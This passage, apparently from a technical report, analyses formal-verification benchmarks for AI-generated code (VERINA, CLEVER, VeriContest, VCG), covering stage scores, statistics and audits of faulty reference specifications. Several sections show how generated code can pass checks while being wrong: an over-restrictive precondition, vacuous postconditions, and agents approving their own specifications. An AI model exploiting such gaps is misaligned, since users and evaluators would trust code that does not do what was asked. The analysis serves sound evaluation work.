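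A more complete specification can lower the end-to-end score. When Kimi-K2.7-Code listed constraints first in the Rust tasks, its average coverage of the obligations rose from 70% to 76%. But Verus accepted 60 programs instead of 91, and joint successes fell from 57 to 43.

For example, the program in one C task adds the number at one memory location to the number at another. Claude Sonnet 5's fuller specification also included a guarantee that the number being added would not change. That is false if both locations are the same, which the specification did not rule out. Frama-C had verified the program under the simpler specification but could not prove the new guarantee.

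The coverage rule can also count an incorrect program as a joint success. Suppose a model writes code for removeElement that ignores k and always removes the first element, and gives it two preconditions, that k is smaller than the size of the array and that k is zero. The required precondition implies the first of these, which is enough for coverage under the published formula. The model's postconditions can be exactly right, and the verifier will accept the code because the second precondition limits k to zero.

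Qian and colleagues acknowledge that coverage doesn't rule out excessive restrictions. An evaluator could detect them by checking that the required preconditions together imply all of the model's preconditions. Running the code on ordinary tests would also expose this program.

### Results as first published

The table gives the best result from each evaluation.

| Evaluation | Date | Result | Attempts |
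|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 2025 | o3 and o4-mini, 3.2% | one, averaged over five samples |
| CLEVER | 2025 | several systems, 0.6% (1 of 161) | repeated, within 600 seconds |
| VeriContest | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, 6.76% | one |
| VeriCodeBench | September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5, 60.3% | one |
| VeriCodeBench, with CodeNova | September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5, 65.5% | repair with verifier feedback |
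| VeriGen-C, on three sets of C tasks | October 2026 | 44.5%, 80.0% and 58.7% | repair with verifier feedback |
| VCG, on VeriContest's LeetCode problems | November 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, 7.79% | repair with verifier feedback |

On VERINA, o3 wrote both correct code and a correct specification for 41.2% of problems, but for only 3.2% when a proof was also required. Agents have since proved nearly all of VERINA's theorems when given the code and specification, so 3.2% is a poor estimate of what current systems would score. CLEVER's figure is out of date for the same reason.

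The 6.76% on VeriContest and the roughly 60% on VeriCodeBench come from different problems, models and ways of testing specifications, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress between May and September. VeriContest has competition problems whose reference proofs have a median length of 94 lines, while VeriCodeBench has mostly short functions chosen to cover features of each language. Within VeriContest, GPT-5.5's score fell from 10.0% on LeetCode's easy problems to 1.6% on the hard ones.

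VeriGen-C's scores come from a more lenient test of the specification. A solution succeeds if Frama-C verifies it and the specification keeps some non-trivial content from the description, a judgment that relies partly on a language model. A specification that omits part of the task could therefore pass. The absolute scores are less informative than the comparison with Wang and Sun's baseline, a single attempt without VeriGen-C's guidance and repair, which scored 5.5%, 44.3% and 6.5% on the same three sets.

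### An agent pipeline on VeriContest

Vempaty and colleagues built VCG, a pipeline that divides the work among seven agents. The agents plan the program, write Dafny specifications and code, and repair failed proofs. Software then translates the result into Rust. VCG also rejects any component whose postconditions never refer to a definition from its specification file.

That safeguard catches missing specifications but not weak ones. In one of Vempaty and colleagues' examples, the task is to return the largest number in an array, but the specification file accepts any number of at least zero. A program that returns 0 for the array 5, 3, 7 verifies and passes the safeguard.

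They made ten attempts at each of 687 LeetCode problems from VeriContest.

| Result | Attempts | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 6,870 | 100% |
| Dafny verified every component | 1,545 | 22.5% |
| The program also passed hidden tests | 1,316 | 19.2% |
| The specification also passed VeriContest's checks | 535 | 7.8% |

About half of the fully verified programs, 781 of 1,545, passed the hidden tests but failed the specification checks. Some of those specifications may be correct, but the checks couldn't confirm them. Even so, reporting only verified programs would have overstated the success rate, giving 22.5% instead of 7.8%.

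Vempaty and colleagues compare VCG's 7.79% success rate with two single-attempt results on the LeetCode problems, 5.51% for GPT-5.5 and 1.88% for Claude Opus 4.7. They caution that the budgets, repair procedures and test software differed, so the comparison doesn't show that VCG is better. The 7.79% is the average success rate of one attempt, so making ten attempts per problem doesn't inflate it.

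The benchmark has also grown from the 946 problems Vempaty and colleagues describe to 1,006, including 722 from LeetCode. GPT-5.5's scores by difficulty in the current version imply that it solved about 51 of those 722, or 7.1%. Using this rate removes most of GPT-5.5's apparent deficit against VCG, although VCG's rate comes from a different set of problems.

### What each rule rewards

The next table applies the rules to five possible answers to removeElement, as if every benchmark included the problem. In each case, the verifier accepts the model's proof that its code meets its own specification.

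| Answer | Verifier alone | VERINA | CLEVER | VeriContest | Self-Spec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code, but the postcondition fixes only the length | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Correct code, and the postcondition repeats the library call | pass | needs a further proof | needs further proofs | pass | pass if the solver can derive the obligations |
| Code and specification both count positions from one | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
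| Code always removes the first element, and an extra precondition requires k to be zero | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Code and specification have no precondition and leave the array unchanged if k is out of range | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |

VERINA and CLEVER reward reasoning about a specification that the model didn't choose. VeriContest and Self-Spec let the model choose a form of specification that suits its code, as a developer would, but this can make the proof very easy. CLEVER also requires the model to be good at equivalence proofs, which a user with no reference specification would never need.

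The last answer in the table fails because the correct handling of an out-of-range k can't be determined from the description of removeElement. The reference excludes such inputs, but returning the array unchanged is also defensible, and a user might prefer it.

When a short description in VeriCodeBench leaves a detail open, Qian and colleagues settle it by consulting the reference specification. The model can't do this because the reference is hidden, so it may settle the detail differently. The same could happen on the 13 CLEVER problems with ambiguous descriptions.

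Showing the model the reference specification from the start would remove the ambiguity, but the model could then copy the reference and prove equivalence in a single step, because both sides would be the same. The benchmark would no longer test specification writing, only specification-guided code generation. CLEVER avoids this by hiding the reference until the model has finished its own specification.

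A benchmark author can remove much of the ambiguity by improving the description instead. For removeElement, adding "k is always a valid position in the array" would settle the question without giving the model any formal text to copy. If a task allows several reasonable behaviours, the author could write a reference specification for each and accept an answer that matches any of them, provided its code and specification follow the same one.

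## Work out which stage a low score comes from

GPT-5.5 wrote correct code, a correct specification and a valid proof for 6.76% of VeriContest's problems. Anyone trying to raise that figure needs to know how many of the other attempts failed at each stage. The separate scores for the three tasks give a rough idea, but a full breakdown also requires results for the stages together.

### The chain rule

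For a single attempt at a problem, let C mean that the code is correct, S that the specification is correct, and F that the verifier accepts the proof. The probability of all three is

P(C and S and F) = P(C) × P(S given C) × P(F given C and S).

The end-to-end score is the product of each stage's success rate among the problems that passed the earlier stages. This follows from the chain rule of probability and holds however the stages affect one another. Suppose a model writes correct code for 80 of 100 problems, a correct specification for 40 of those 80, and a valid proof for 10 of those 40. Its end-to-end score is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 10%.

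Separate scores give only the first term in the chain. The separate specification score covers all the problems, including those where the model's code was wrong. The separate proof score also covers all the problems, and it measures proofs about the reference code and specification. The last term measures proofs about the model's own code, and only on problems where the model got both the code and the specification right.

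Ye and colleagues published enough joint results to fill in the chain for o3 on VERINA. It wrote correct code for 72.6% of the problems, correct code and a correct specification for 41.2%, and all three parts for 3.2%. Dividing each figure by the one before gives

72.6% × 56.7% × 7.8% = 3.2%.

The 56.7% and 7.8% are this report's calculations, not the paper's, and they assume that o3 coded equally well in the separate and end-to-end runs.

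Out of 100 problems, o3 therefore lost about 27 at the code, 31 at the specification and 38 at the proof. The first two losses depend on which stage is counted first. Starting from o3's specification score of 52.3%, the loss is 48 at the specification and only 11 at the code, because o3 failed at both stages on many problems. Anyone reporting how many points were lost to code errors needs to state the order used.

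### Multiplying the separate scores

If a paper gives no joint results, a reader can estimate them by multiplying the separate scores, assuming that success at one stage is independent of success at another. The products below are new calculations from the published scores.

| Model and benchmark | Scores multiplied | Product | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, VERINA, code and specification | 72.6% × 52.3% | 38.0% | 41.2% |
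| GPT-5.5, VeriContest, all three | 97.51% × 57.16% × 13.82% | 7.7% | 6.76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, VeriContest, all three | 95.43% × 27.24% × 12.52% | 3.3% | 3.58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, VeriContest, all three | 94.14% × 22.56% × 12.92% | 2.7% | 3.68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, VeriContest, all three | 93.84% × 17.30% × 13.52% | 2.2% | 3.48% |

GPT-5.5 is the only one of VeriContest's ten models that did worse end to end than the product predicts.

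The observed score can be higher than the product of the separate scores when the same problems are hard for both code and specifications. Suppose half of a benchmark's problems are easy, and a model gets 90% of the code and 80% of the specifications right on them. On the hard half, it gets 50% and 20% right. Its average scores are 70% for code and 50% for specifications, and their product is 35%. But if code and specification successes are independent within each half, the model gets both right on 72% of the easy problems and 10% of the hard ones, which averages 41%.

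This is a likely explanation for o3's result, since VERINA has the model write the code without seeing the specification and the specification without seeing the code. It isn't clear what makes the same problems easy at both stages. The student-written problems are harder than the ones from Dafny, but o3's code scores on the two groups, 68.4% and 75.9%, are too close for where a problem came from to explain more than about one point of the gap.

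Difficulty ratings don't explain much on VeriContest either. Xie and colleagues give scores for six difficulty bands, so we can do the multiplication within each band. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raises the predicted number of end-to-end successes from 22 to 24, but the model actually had 35.

A second possible reason is that the proof tasks differ. In 26.0% of its failures on VeriContest's separate proof task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed the supplied code or specification. The end-to-end task supplies neither, so this failure can't occur there, and the model's own code may be easier or harder to verify than the reference code.

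For GPT-5.5, the calculation by band predicts 79 successes, but the model had 68. The shortfall is in the easiest Codeforces band, where the model had 14 successes and the prediction is 24. GPT-5.5 may have written code that was harder to prove than the reference code, or its specification errors may have fallen on the problems with the easiest proofs. The totals fit both explanations. The gap could also be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the observed score (5.3% to 8.3%) includes the predicted 7.7%.

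Even if the product exactly matched the observed score, that wouldn't show that the stages are independent, because shared difficulty could raise the joint score while harder proofs lower it by the same amount.

### CLEVER's mismatch

Thakur and colleagues say their end-to-end scores are low largely because problems with easily certified specifications often have code that is hard to prove correct, and vice versa.

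Their counts are too small to confirm this. Out of 161 problems, Claude 3.7 with COPRA certified specifications for two and programs for 14, with one problem in both groups. If the two stages were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 2 × 14 / 161, or about 0.17 problems. The observed overlap is larger, whereas a mismatch should make it smaller. The shared problem is adding two integers, which may be easy at every stage. No system certified more than three specifications, so joint success would have been rare with or without a mismatch.

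Newer agents show little sign of a mismatch. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* reports up to 59 end-to-end successes on the 161 problems under CLEVER's own rule, and no system had more than 67 specifications accepted. Most problems that passed the specification stage therefore passed the code stage too. The agents failed mainly at the specification stage, where faults in the references caused more of Claude Opus 4.6's rejections than its own errors did.

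### Separate syntax errors from wrong answers

The chain rule also applies within a stage. A generated specification must first be valid Verus and then have the right meaning. Xie and colleagues report what share of each model's failures were syntax errors. The approximate counts below are calculated from those shares.

| Model | Specifications without syntax errors, of 1,006 | Correct | Correct share of those without syntax errors |
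|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 694 | 575 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 651 | 274 | 42% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 6 | 4 | too few to judge |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote valid Verus about equally often, so nearly all of the 30-point gap between their specification scores comes from valid specifications that don't correctly describe the problem. Qwen 3.6's score of 0.40% is almost no evidence of whether it understood the problems, because only six of its answers were valid Verus.

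The end-to-end failures differ in the same way. Of Claude Opus 4.7's failures, 57.5% were programs that Verus could read but not verify, while 94.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's were syntax errors. These categories show only what stopped each attempt. Many of Gemini 3 Flash's programs might still fail later checks if their syntax were fixed.

### Replace one part at a time

A substitution test measures how much a stage limits the final score. The evaluator replaces the model's output for that stage with the reference version, leaves the other stages to the model, and compares the new score with the original one.

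The evaluator can't substitute a reference proof for the model's proof in this way, because a reference proof applies only to the reference code and specification. The evaluator can instead drop the proof requirement, or give the model's code and specification to a stronger prover. If the stronger prover succeeds, the original model failed to prove a provable theorem. If it disproves the theorem, the code and specification don't match.

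The next table shows invented results for a model that writes code and specifications independently. Success requires correct code, a correct specification and, except in the last row, the model's own proof that the two agree.

| Code | Specification | Proof required | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| model's | model's | yes | 12 |
| reference | model's | yes | 15 |
| model's | reference | yes | 30 |
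| reference | reference | yes | 40 |
| model's | model's | no | 45 |

Supplying the reference code adds only 3 successes, while supplying the reference specification adds 18. Dropping the proof requirement adds 33, so proofs limit the score most. Supplying both references adds 28, more than the combined 21 from supplying each alone, because the model needs both on some problems.

The model proved 12 (27%) of the 45 problems where its own code and specification were right, compared with 40% when it was given the reference code and specification. The two percentages cover different problems, so they don't show whether the model's own work is harder to prove. To find out, the evaluator should check how many of the same 45 the model can prove with the references. If it can prove 20, using its own code and specification led to eight fewer proofs.

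Qian and colleagues gave models the reference specifications from VeriCodeBench before asking them to write code. Averaged over four models and four languages, the share of programs that the verifier accepted rose from 71.0% to 86.9%.

That comparison understates the effect, because with their own specifications the models achieved joint success on only 44.1% of problems. The reference specifications cover every obligation by construction, so joint success rose by 43 points, not 16. (The 86.9% and both gains are new calculations from the published results.)

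Kimi-K2.7-Code's results in Rust show how much the choice of measure matters. Verus accepted 91 of its 100 programs both with the model's own specifications and with the references, but joint success rose from 57 with its own specifications to 91 with the references. The two sets of 91 also differ, since the model gained four problems with the references and lost four others.

Two of the four losses involved multiplication. The reference specifications for those problems require a proof that the result can't overflow, which the generated ones had left out. But the reference specification helped on a C problem about doubling the numbers in an array. Frama-C proved 12 of 13 conditions with a generated specification and then timed out. It proved all 14 with the reference, which states the range of numbers that can be doubled safely.

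Qian and colleagues therefore warn against reading the gap as a direct measure of specification errors. The substitution changes both what the model knows and what it has to prove. The new code may also differ by chance, so an evaluator should repeat both versions of the test several times.

### How much a small difference means

VERINA has 189 problems, so a score of 3.2% means solving about six. If we treat the problems as a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval for six successes is about 1.5% to 6.8%. A model that solved nine would score 4.8%, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

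Conditional terms are less certain still, because they rest on fewer problems. The 7.8% in o3's chain is about six successes in 78 problems, with an interval from about 4% to 16%. That interval includes o3's separate proof score of 4.9%, so we can't conclude from these figures that o3's own code was easier for it to prove than the reference code.

Some of this uncertainty comes from the choice of problems and some from variation in a model's answers. Ye and colleagues averaged five answers per problem, which reduces only the second kind. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about four percentage points for a model that scores 50% on 164 questions. Comparing two models on the same questions and averaging over many answers can reduce the standard error of the difference to one or two points.

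A paired test uses the fact that both models attempted the same problems. McNemar's test, which Xie and colleagues use, counts only the problems that exactly one model solved. If the models are equally good, each should have solved about half of these.

- On proofs, GPT-5.5 scored 13.82% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 12.92%. A split at least as uneven as theirs would occur 45% of the time between equally good models, so the test gives no reason to rank one above the other. It doesn't show that they are equal either.
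- End to end, GPT-5.5 solved 68 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 35. The corresponding probability is less than one in 10,000.

When many pairs of models on a leaderboard are compared, some gaps will look convincing by chance. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After correcting for the 36 possible pairs, the paper found that three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not statistically significant.

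Rankings can also change when an evaluator uses fewer problems. On VeriContest's task of writing code from both a description and a specification, GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 84.49% to 80.62%. On the 300-problem Lite version, Claude Opus 4.7 leads by 83.33% to 82.67%, a difference of two problems.

### What a results table should contain

For each model, a table of stage scores should give:

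- the number of problems, the number of answers per problem, and whether the separate and joint scores come from the same answers;
- the separate score for each stage, with the inputs the model received;
- the number of problems with both code and specification correct, and the number with all three parts correct;
- whether each proof concerns the model's own code and specification or the reference versions;
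- the number of failures from syntax errors, wrong code, wrong specifications and failed proofs, with undecided results listed separately;
- the results of any substitution test, under the same definition of success as the end-to-end score;
- a confidence interval for each score, and a paired test for any claim that one model is better than another.

The evaluator should also publish a file with the result of every attempt at every stage. Readers can then calculate the conditional terms, compare models with paired tests, and recalculate the scores if a reference specification turns out to be wrong.

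## Audit the benchmark before trusting its scores

Scores for each stage are reliable only if the benchmark's own parts are correct. If a reference specification is wrong, a model that interpreted the task correctly can fail, and another can succeed by proving that its program meets the wrong requirement. Both happened often in CLEVER.

### The audit of CLEVER

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* is an audit by Alessandro Sosso, Akhil Arora and Bas Spitters of Aarhus University. They ran three agents on all 161 entries: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model. Each agent could run Lean and search its library, and had one hour per attempt, except the slower Kimi, which had four hours.

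If an agent couldn't prove its specification equivalent to CLEVER's hidden reference, it had to report that it had simply failed, that one of the specifications was wrong, or that both were reasonable readings of the description. It had to support either of the last two claims with arguments or counterexamples.

In Claude's first run, all 161 specifications compiled, and Claude proved 59 of them equivalent to the reference. It attributed 66 of the other cases to an error in the reference, 9 to an error in its own specification, 1 to errors in both, and 22 to differences in interpretation. The remaining 4 attempts ran out of time.

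The auditors combined Claude's results from three runs with different prompts and inspected them by hand. They then sent every finding to CLEVER's authors, who accepted all of them and are correcting the benchmark:

- 80 entries have an arguably wrong reference specification;
- 4 entries are infeasible because of parts that a model cannot change;
- 13 entries have a sound reference, but their descriptions allow another reading.

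Two entries are in two of these groups, so 95 of the 161 have at least one problem.

The infeasible entries include the one about Fibonacci primes. Another asks for numbers from the Collatz sequence, and a correctness proof would essentially have to settle the Collatz conjecture, the open question of whether that sequence always reaches 1. A third requires the program to return a root of a polynomial as a fraction, but some polynomials, such as x³ + 2, have no root that is a fraction. The fourth relies on a supplied function that returns nothing on division by zero, a case the rest of the file doesn't handle.

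The other two agents, GPT-5.4 and Kimi, did not contribute to the combined list, but their reports support its findings. At least one of them reported a reference error for 77 of the 81 entries with a faulty reference or supplied function. GPT-5.4 also objected to 8 references that the list treats as sound, including 5 of the 13 with a second reading.

Whether a reference is wrong or just unusual is partly a matter of judgement. Entry 27 asks for a function that swaps the case of each letter, but its reference requires only that each output letter have the opposite case, so "b" could become "X". The audit lists this as an error, although its appendix describes it as an uncommon but defensible reading.

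### How the references went wrong

Five of the 80 entries have two kinds of error, so the counts below add up to 85.

| Error | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "And" written for "implies", or the reverse | 15 | no output is acceptable if the input text contains a digit |
| Missing parentheses | 12 | a program meant to swap upper and lower case can return its input unchanged |
| A requirement that also covers invalid inputs | 7 | a list must have length n even if n is negative |
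| Unexpected behavior of Lean's numbers, types or default values | 11 | the "first character" of an empty string is "A", which then counts as a vowel |
| A clause that is too easy to satisfy | 5 | an "or" cancels the requirement to return the longest string |
| A wrong reading of the task | 21 | the specification for an encryption function describes decryption |
| A missing or unnecessary condition | 14 | a program can drop repeated values from a list |

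Entry 50, which belongs in the first row, asks for a function that decodes text in which every letter has moved five places along the alphabet. Let P(s) mean that the input s contains only letters, and let Q(s, r) stand for the conditions on the result r. The reference requires, for every s,

P(s) ∧ Q(s, r),

when it should require

P(s) ⇒ Q(s, r).

For the input "abc", P is true and the two versions require the same thing. For "a1", P is false. Whatever the program returns, the intended version is then true, because it requires nothing for invalid inputs, and the version with "and" is false. Since a program has to meet the specification on every input, no program can meet the version with "and", and a model that writes a perfect decoder cannot prove it correct.

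A specification can also be too weak. The task in entry 84 is to write a number in binary. The reference specification requires, in effect, that if the result contains only binary digits, it must be the right number, so a program that returns "x" satisfies it.

Most of these errors are hard to spot in review because the formula reads like the right English sentence. In 48 of the 80 entries, at least one error comes from how Lean interprets the formula. Almost none of the errors in Claude's own specifications were of this kind; most were missing requirements.

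Faulty references also produced false successes. Claude proved 104 programs correct against CLEVER's references, but 34 of those references are faulty. So about a third of its successes at the code stage don't show that the program matches its description.

### 59 of 161, or 96.2%

The audit scores end-to-end performance in two ways, with very different results. One follows CLEVER's official rule. The other has the agent prove its code against its own specification, accepts any specification judged to be a valid reading, and excludes the four infeasible entries. An intermediate version helps explain the gap.

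| What counts as success | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official rule, out of 161 | 59 | 56 | 35 |
| Code proved against the agent's own specification, which is proved equivalent to the reference, out of 157 | 60 | 57 | 38 |
| Code proved against the agent's own specification, which is judged valid, out of 157 | 151 (96.2%) | 142 (90.4%) | 118 (75.2%) |

Nearly all of the gap comes from replacing the equivalence proof with a judgement of validity, while changing the target of the code proof makes almost no difference.

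The agents made that judgement themselves, with a new run of the same model comparing the specification with the reference and deciding whether it was an acceptable reading. The auditors inspected Claude's results by hand, but the CLEVER team reviewed only the claims about their benchmark, not the agents' specifications. A model that misread a description could therefore approve its own misreading and then prove code that follows it. The comparison did miss some errors in Claude's specifications, which Claude found when it went on to write proofs. The 96.2% also counts an entry if either of two runs succeeded. Claude's better single run reached 92.4%.

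It is fairer to keep the official rule and drop only the entries that are infeasible or have a faulty reference or supplied function. All 59 of Claude's successes are among the 78 remaining entries, so its score is 76%. This score relies on the audit's list, which the CLEVER team confirmed, and not on an agent's opinion of its own specification.

Dropping the 12 remaining entries with a second reading would raise the score to 59 out of 66, or 89%. This figure is biased upwards because the group includes only entries for which none of Claude's specifications matched the reference, so dropping them removes only failures.

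### Why two impossible specifications count as equivalent

The audit also found a fault in CLEVER's equivalence theorem, which states that every program meets the reference specification if and only if it meets the generated one.

Suppose the reference for removeElement had the same mistake as entry 50 and required, for every array and every k, that k be smaller than the array size and that the result be correct. Suppose a model wrote that k must be smaller than the array size and that the result must be empty. The two specifications disagree about every array with more than one element, but CLEVER's theorem holds for them:

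1. Take any program f and run it on the array 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with k = 5. Since 5 is not smaller than 5, the output cannot meet the reference, so R(f) is false.
2. The same input violates the generated specification, so G(f) is false.
3. Two false statements are equivalent, so R(f) ⇔ G(f) is true.
4. Nothing in the argument depends on f, so the equivalence holds for every program.

The argument works for any two specifications that no program can satisfy, even if different inputs make them impossible. A correct specification isn't equivalent to an impossible reference, because some program satisfies the correct one. When the reference is impossible, CLEVER therefore rejects correct specifications and accepts impossible ones.

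Claude proved two equivalences of this kind, on entries 67 and 160. They inflate only its specification score. They can't raise its end-to-end score because no program can meet an impossible reference, so the code stage must fail.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* proposes two repairs. One is to require that, on every input, any given program meets one specification exactly when it meets the other. The removeElement pair would fail this test at k = 2, where one specification accepts 1, 2, 4, 5 and the other accepts only an empty array. But the test can also reject a good specification that refers to the program's other outputs. For example, one Fibonacci specification might give each value directly, while another requires each output to be the sum of the program's two previous outputs. Only a correct program meets either specification on every input, but a program that always returns 0 meets the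 second at n = 5 and not the first.

The other repair is to require a witness for each specification, meaning a program proved to meet it. Once the generated specification is proved equivalent to the reference, one witness is enough for both, since any program that meets the reference also meets the generated specification. A benchmark author could therefore fix the problem for every model by supplying a witness for each reference. CLEVER came with complete correctness proofs for only four entries.

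### Three things that "verified" can mean

Vempaty and colleagues make a related point about programs whose specifications the model wrote. They separate three properties that a single "verified" percentage can conflate:

- acceptance, meaning that the verifier accepts the program;
- binding, meaning that the proof is tied to a stated specification;
- fidelity, meaning that the specification captures what the user asked for.

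They test for binding with the safeguard from their own pipeline, VCG, which requires a postcondition to mention a definition from the specification file. The check only inspects the text, so it takes less than ten milliseconds.

They applied it to their rerun of the 2025 Dafny pipeline, the one whose example prompt has no postcondition.

| Benchmark | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs that pass the binding check |
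|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

The 98.1% that fail the check are not necessarily vacuous. A postcondition written directly in the method, such as "the result is twice x", states a real requirement but fails because it refers to nothing in the specification file. The check also accepts a named predicate that is always true. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge this caveat, and the pipeline never asked the model to follow their naming convention. The middle column is better evidence, since a program with no postcondition has no stated result to prove.

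In VCG, every verified component passes this check by design. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on a Rust version of MBPP, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on VeriContest's LeetCode problems. Weak specifications are one likely cause, but errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could also cause these failures.

Verifiers also accept specifications from other pipelines that don't capture the intended behavior. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 programs with model-written specifications that Verus had accepted. It checked for trivial conditions, ran tests, and tried to prove each specification equivalent to a reference. Only 42.3% passed all three checks. Tests alone rejected 23.6%, and of the specifications that passed every available test, 63.2% were proved equivalent to the reference. Some of the others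 may also be equivalent, or the reference may be wrong.

### An audit procedure

The same distinction applies to a benchmark's references, which Lean or Verus can accept even when they are wrong. Four checks cover most of the known faults, but none is sufficient alone.

| Check | What it finds well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Property-based tests | references that accept wrong outputs | faults on inputs that the tests don't cover |
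| A witness program | references that no program can meet | references that are too weak |
| Adversarial reading | ambiguous descriptions and misread tasks | a misreading that every reader shares |
| Proofs of the negated theorem | false theorems and contradictory requirements | a true theorem about the wrong requirement |

Property-based tests are a good place to start because they require few resources. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) take each test in a benchmark and check that the input meets the precondition, that the expected output meets the postcondition, and that no other output meets the postcondition. For the last check, software tries random outputs and small changes to the expected one, such as a number that is slightly off or a list with an element missing.

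These tests found faults in 18 CLEVER entries and 13 VERINA entries within a day on one laptop, without a language model. Finding the VERINA faults took nine minutes of testing. Using the prover Aristotle to compare VERINA's references with newly generated specifications took about eight hours and helped bring VERINA's total to 16. VERINA's developers have addressed 15 of them.

Such tests missed most of the faulty references that the Aarhus audit found in CLEVER. Of the 80 entries the audit lists with faulty references, only 14 are also on the published list of 18 that the tests found. Many of the other 66 go wrong only on unusual inputs, which a benchmark's own tests may not include. Auditors should add inputs such as an empty list, zero and text with unexpected characters.

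Two more of the 18 are among the entries whose descriptions allow a second reading. Their references accept the right elements in any order, but a test that expects a single correct output will treat a reordered list as an error. A failed test is therefore a reason to reread the description, but it doesn't prove a defect. One of the last two entries has a fault in its reference code. The other is a specification that GPT-5.4 had also objected to but the audit counts as sound, so the audit may have missed an error there.

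The next step is to prove that at least one program meets each reference specification. This would have exposed the impossible specification in entry 50. The auditor should also confirm that some input meets the precondition, since anything follows from a condition that is never true. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reproduces a case in which a model had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, and because no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the false claim became provable.

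Proving that some program meets a specification doesn't show that the specification is strong enough. The palindrome problem is one of the four CLEVER entries that came with a proof, yet its reference specification also accepts a program that always returns false. An auditor can check for this weakness by trying to prove that a useless program, such as one that returns the same value for every input, meets the specification. If the proof succeeds, the specification needs repair.

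Adversarial reading means looking for an interpretation of the description that the reference rejects. Readers should not see the reference, or they may adopt its interpretation. One CLEVER description requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but doesn't specify whether a single-digit month is acceptable. The author can clarify this by adding a sentence.

Models can propose readings of a benchmark entry, but people have to judge which ones are acceptable. In the Aarhus audit, Claude wrote 290 candidate specifications for 105 entries when asked for every acceptable reading. Only 15 were equivalent to the reference specification, and some of the others were plainly wrong.

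When specifications from several models differ from the reference in the same way, the reference deserves a closer look. In the *VerusEval* study, Wang and colleagues looked for references that omitted a guarantee found in most of the generated specifications, along with other warning signs. They selected 61 of 762 references for review and identified 36 probable defects. Because they chose references that looked suspect, these figures don't show how common defects are. In one case, the reference for finding the smallest number in an array didn't require the result to be in the array, but all 11 accepted specifications, from five models, did. After the researchers added that requirement, 10 of the 11 were provably equivalent to the reference. Agreement alone doesn't justify such a change, since models can all require too much, so the auditor has to check that the task calls for the extra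 guarantee.

The last check on a proof task is to try to disprove its theorem by proving that the reference code does not meet the reference specification. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) searches for a counterexample with random inputs, then has a model turn it into a disproof. This method disproved 23 theorems from VERINA, 10 from CLEVER and 14 from AlgoVeri. A disproof shows only that the code and the specification don't match, so someone still has to decide which one is wrong.

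*Vero* also accepts proofs that specifications are impossible or contradictory. The audit of the benchmark found 38 faulty specifications in nine of its 43 software repositories. In one repository, a specification required the character "=" to count as padding, while another required the program to reject every character in a range that includes "=". Human reviewers had missed this conflict, which was proved in one line.

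The researchers reviewed every disproof by hand before changing anything, and they had to check the repairs too. Four specifications about counting bits failed for very long inputs, and the first repair was also wrong. After the final repair, the team proved that the reference code meets the corrected specifications, rather than only checking that the old counterexample no longer worked.

Disproofs rarely expose a specification that is too weak, because the theorem about it is usually true. In the CLEVER audit, Claude's attempts to prove programs against the references exposed only 44 of the 81 faulty entries. In 13 of the 17 cases where the fault had weakened the specification, Claude proved a program correct anyway. An audit that examines only the problems models fail will therefore miss many of the errors that raise scores. Auditors should also check a random sample of successes, and rescore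 every model on the corrected benchmark.

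## Extend the tasks from single functions to libraries

Agents can now prove nearly every theorem in VERINA and VeriContest, but those theorems mostly concern one short program at a time. A library is a set of functions that share data types and call one another, so its specifications have to work together.

### One function's specification is another's assumption

Suppose a library stores a queue as an array. Its dequeue function takes a non-empty array s and removes the first element by calling removeElement with k = 0. The postcondition of dequeue requires the result to have one element fewer than s, with result[i] = s[i + 1] at every position i. For the queue 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the result is 2, 3, 4, 5.

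Dafny and Verus check each of these functions separately. At the call to removeElement, the verifier checks that the inputs meet the precondition and then assumes only the postcondition, without using the function's code. A programmer can therefore rewrite removeElement without redoing its callers' proofs, as long as the new code still meets the specification.

Now suppose the postcondition of removeElement specifies only the length of the result. The code of removeElement is correct and still passes its own check. But when dequeue calls it, the verifier can use only the fact that the result has four elements. Both [2, 3, 4, 5] and [1, 2, 3, 4] satisfy that condition, so the verifier can't prove the postcondition of dequeue. It reports the error in dequeue, whose code and specification are correct, although the postcondition that needs repair is in removeElement.

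| Fault in removeElement | Its own check | Effect on dequeue |
|---|---|---|
| The postcondition fixes only the length | passes | the proof fails |
| The precondition requires k to be smaller than the size minus one | passes | the proof fails, because of queues with one element |
| The specification is right, but the code doesn't meet it | fails | the proof succeeds, but dequeue can return wrong answers |

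The last row is a reason to count a caller's proof only if the functions it calls have proofs too.

A weak specification is less of an obstacle in Lean, since a proof about dequeue can unfold the definition of removeElement. But the model then has to work out facts that a better theorem would have provided, and the proof may break when someone changes the code.

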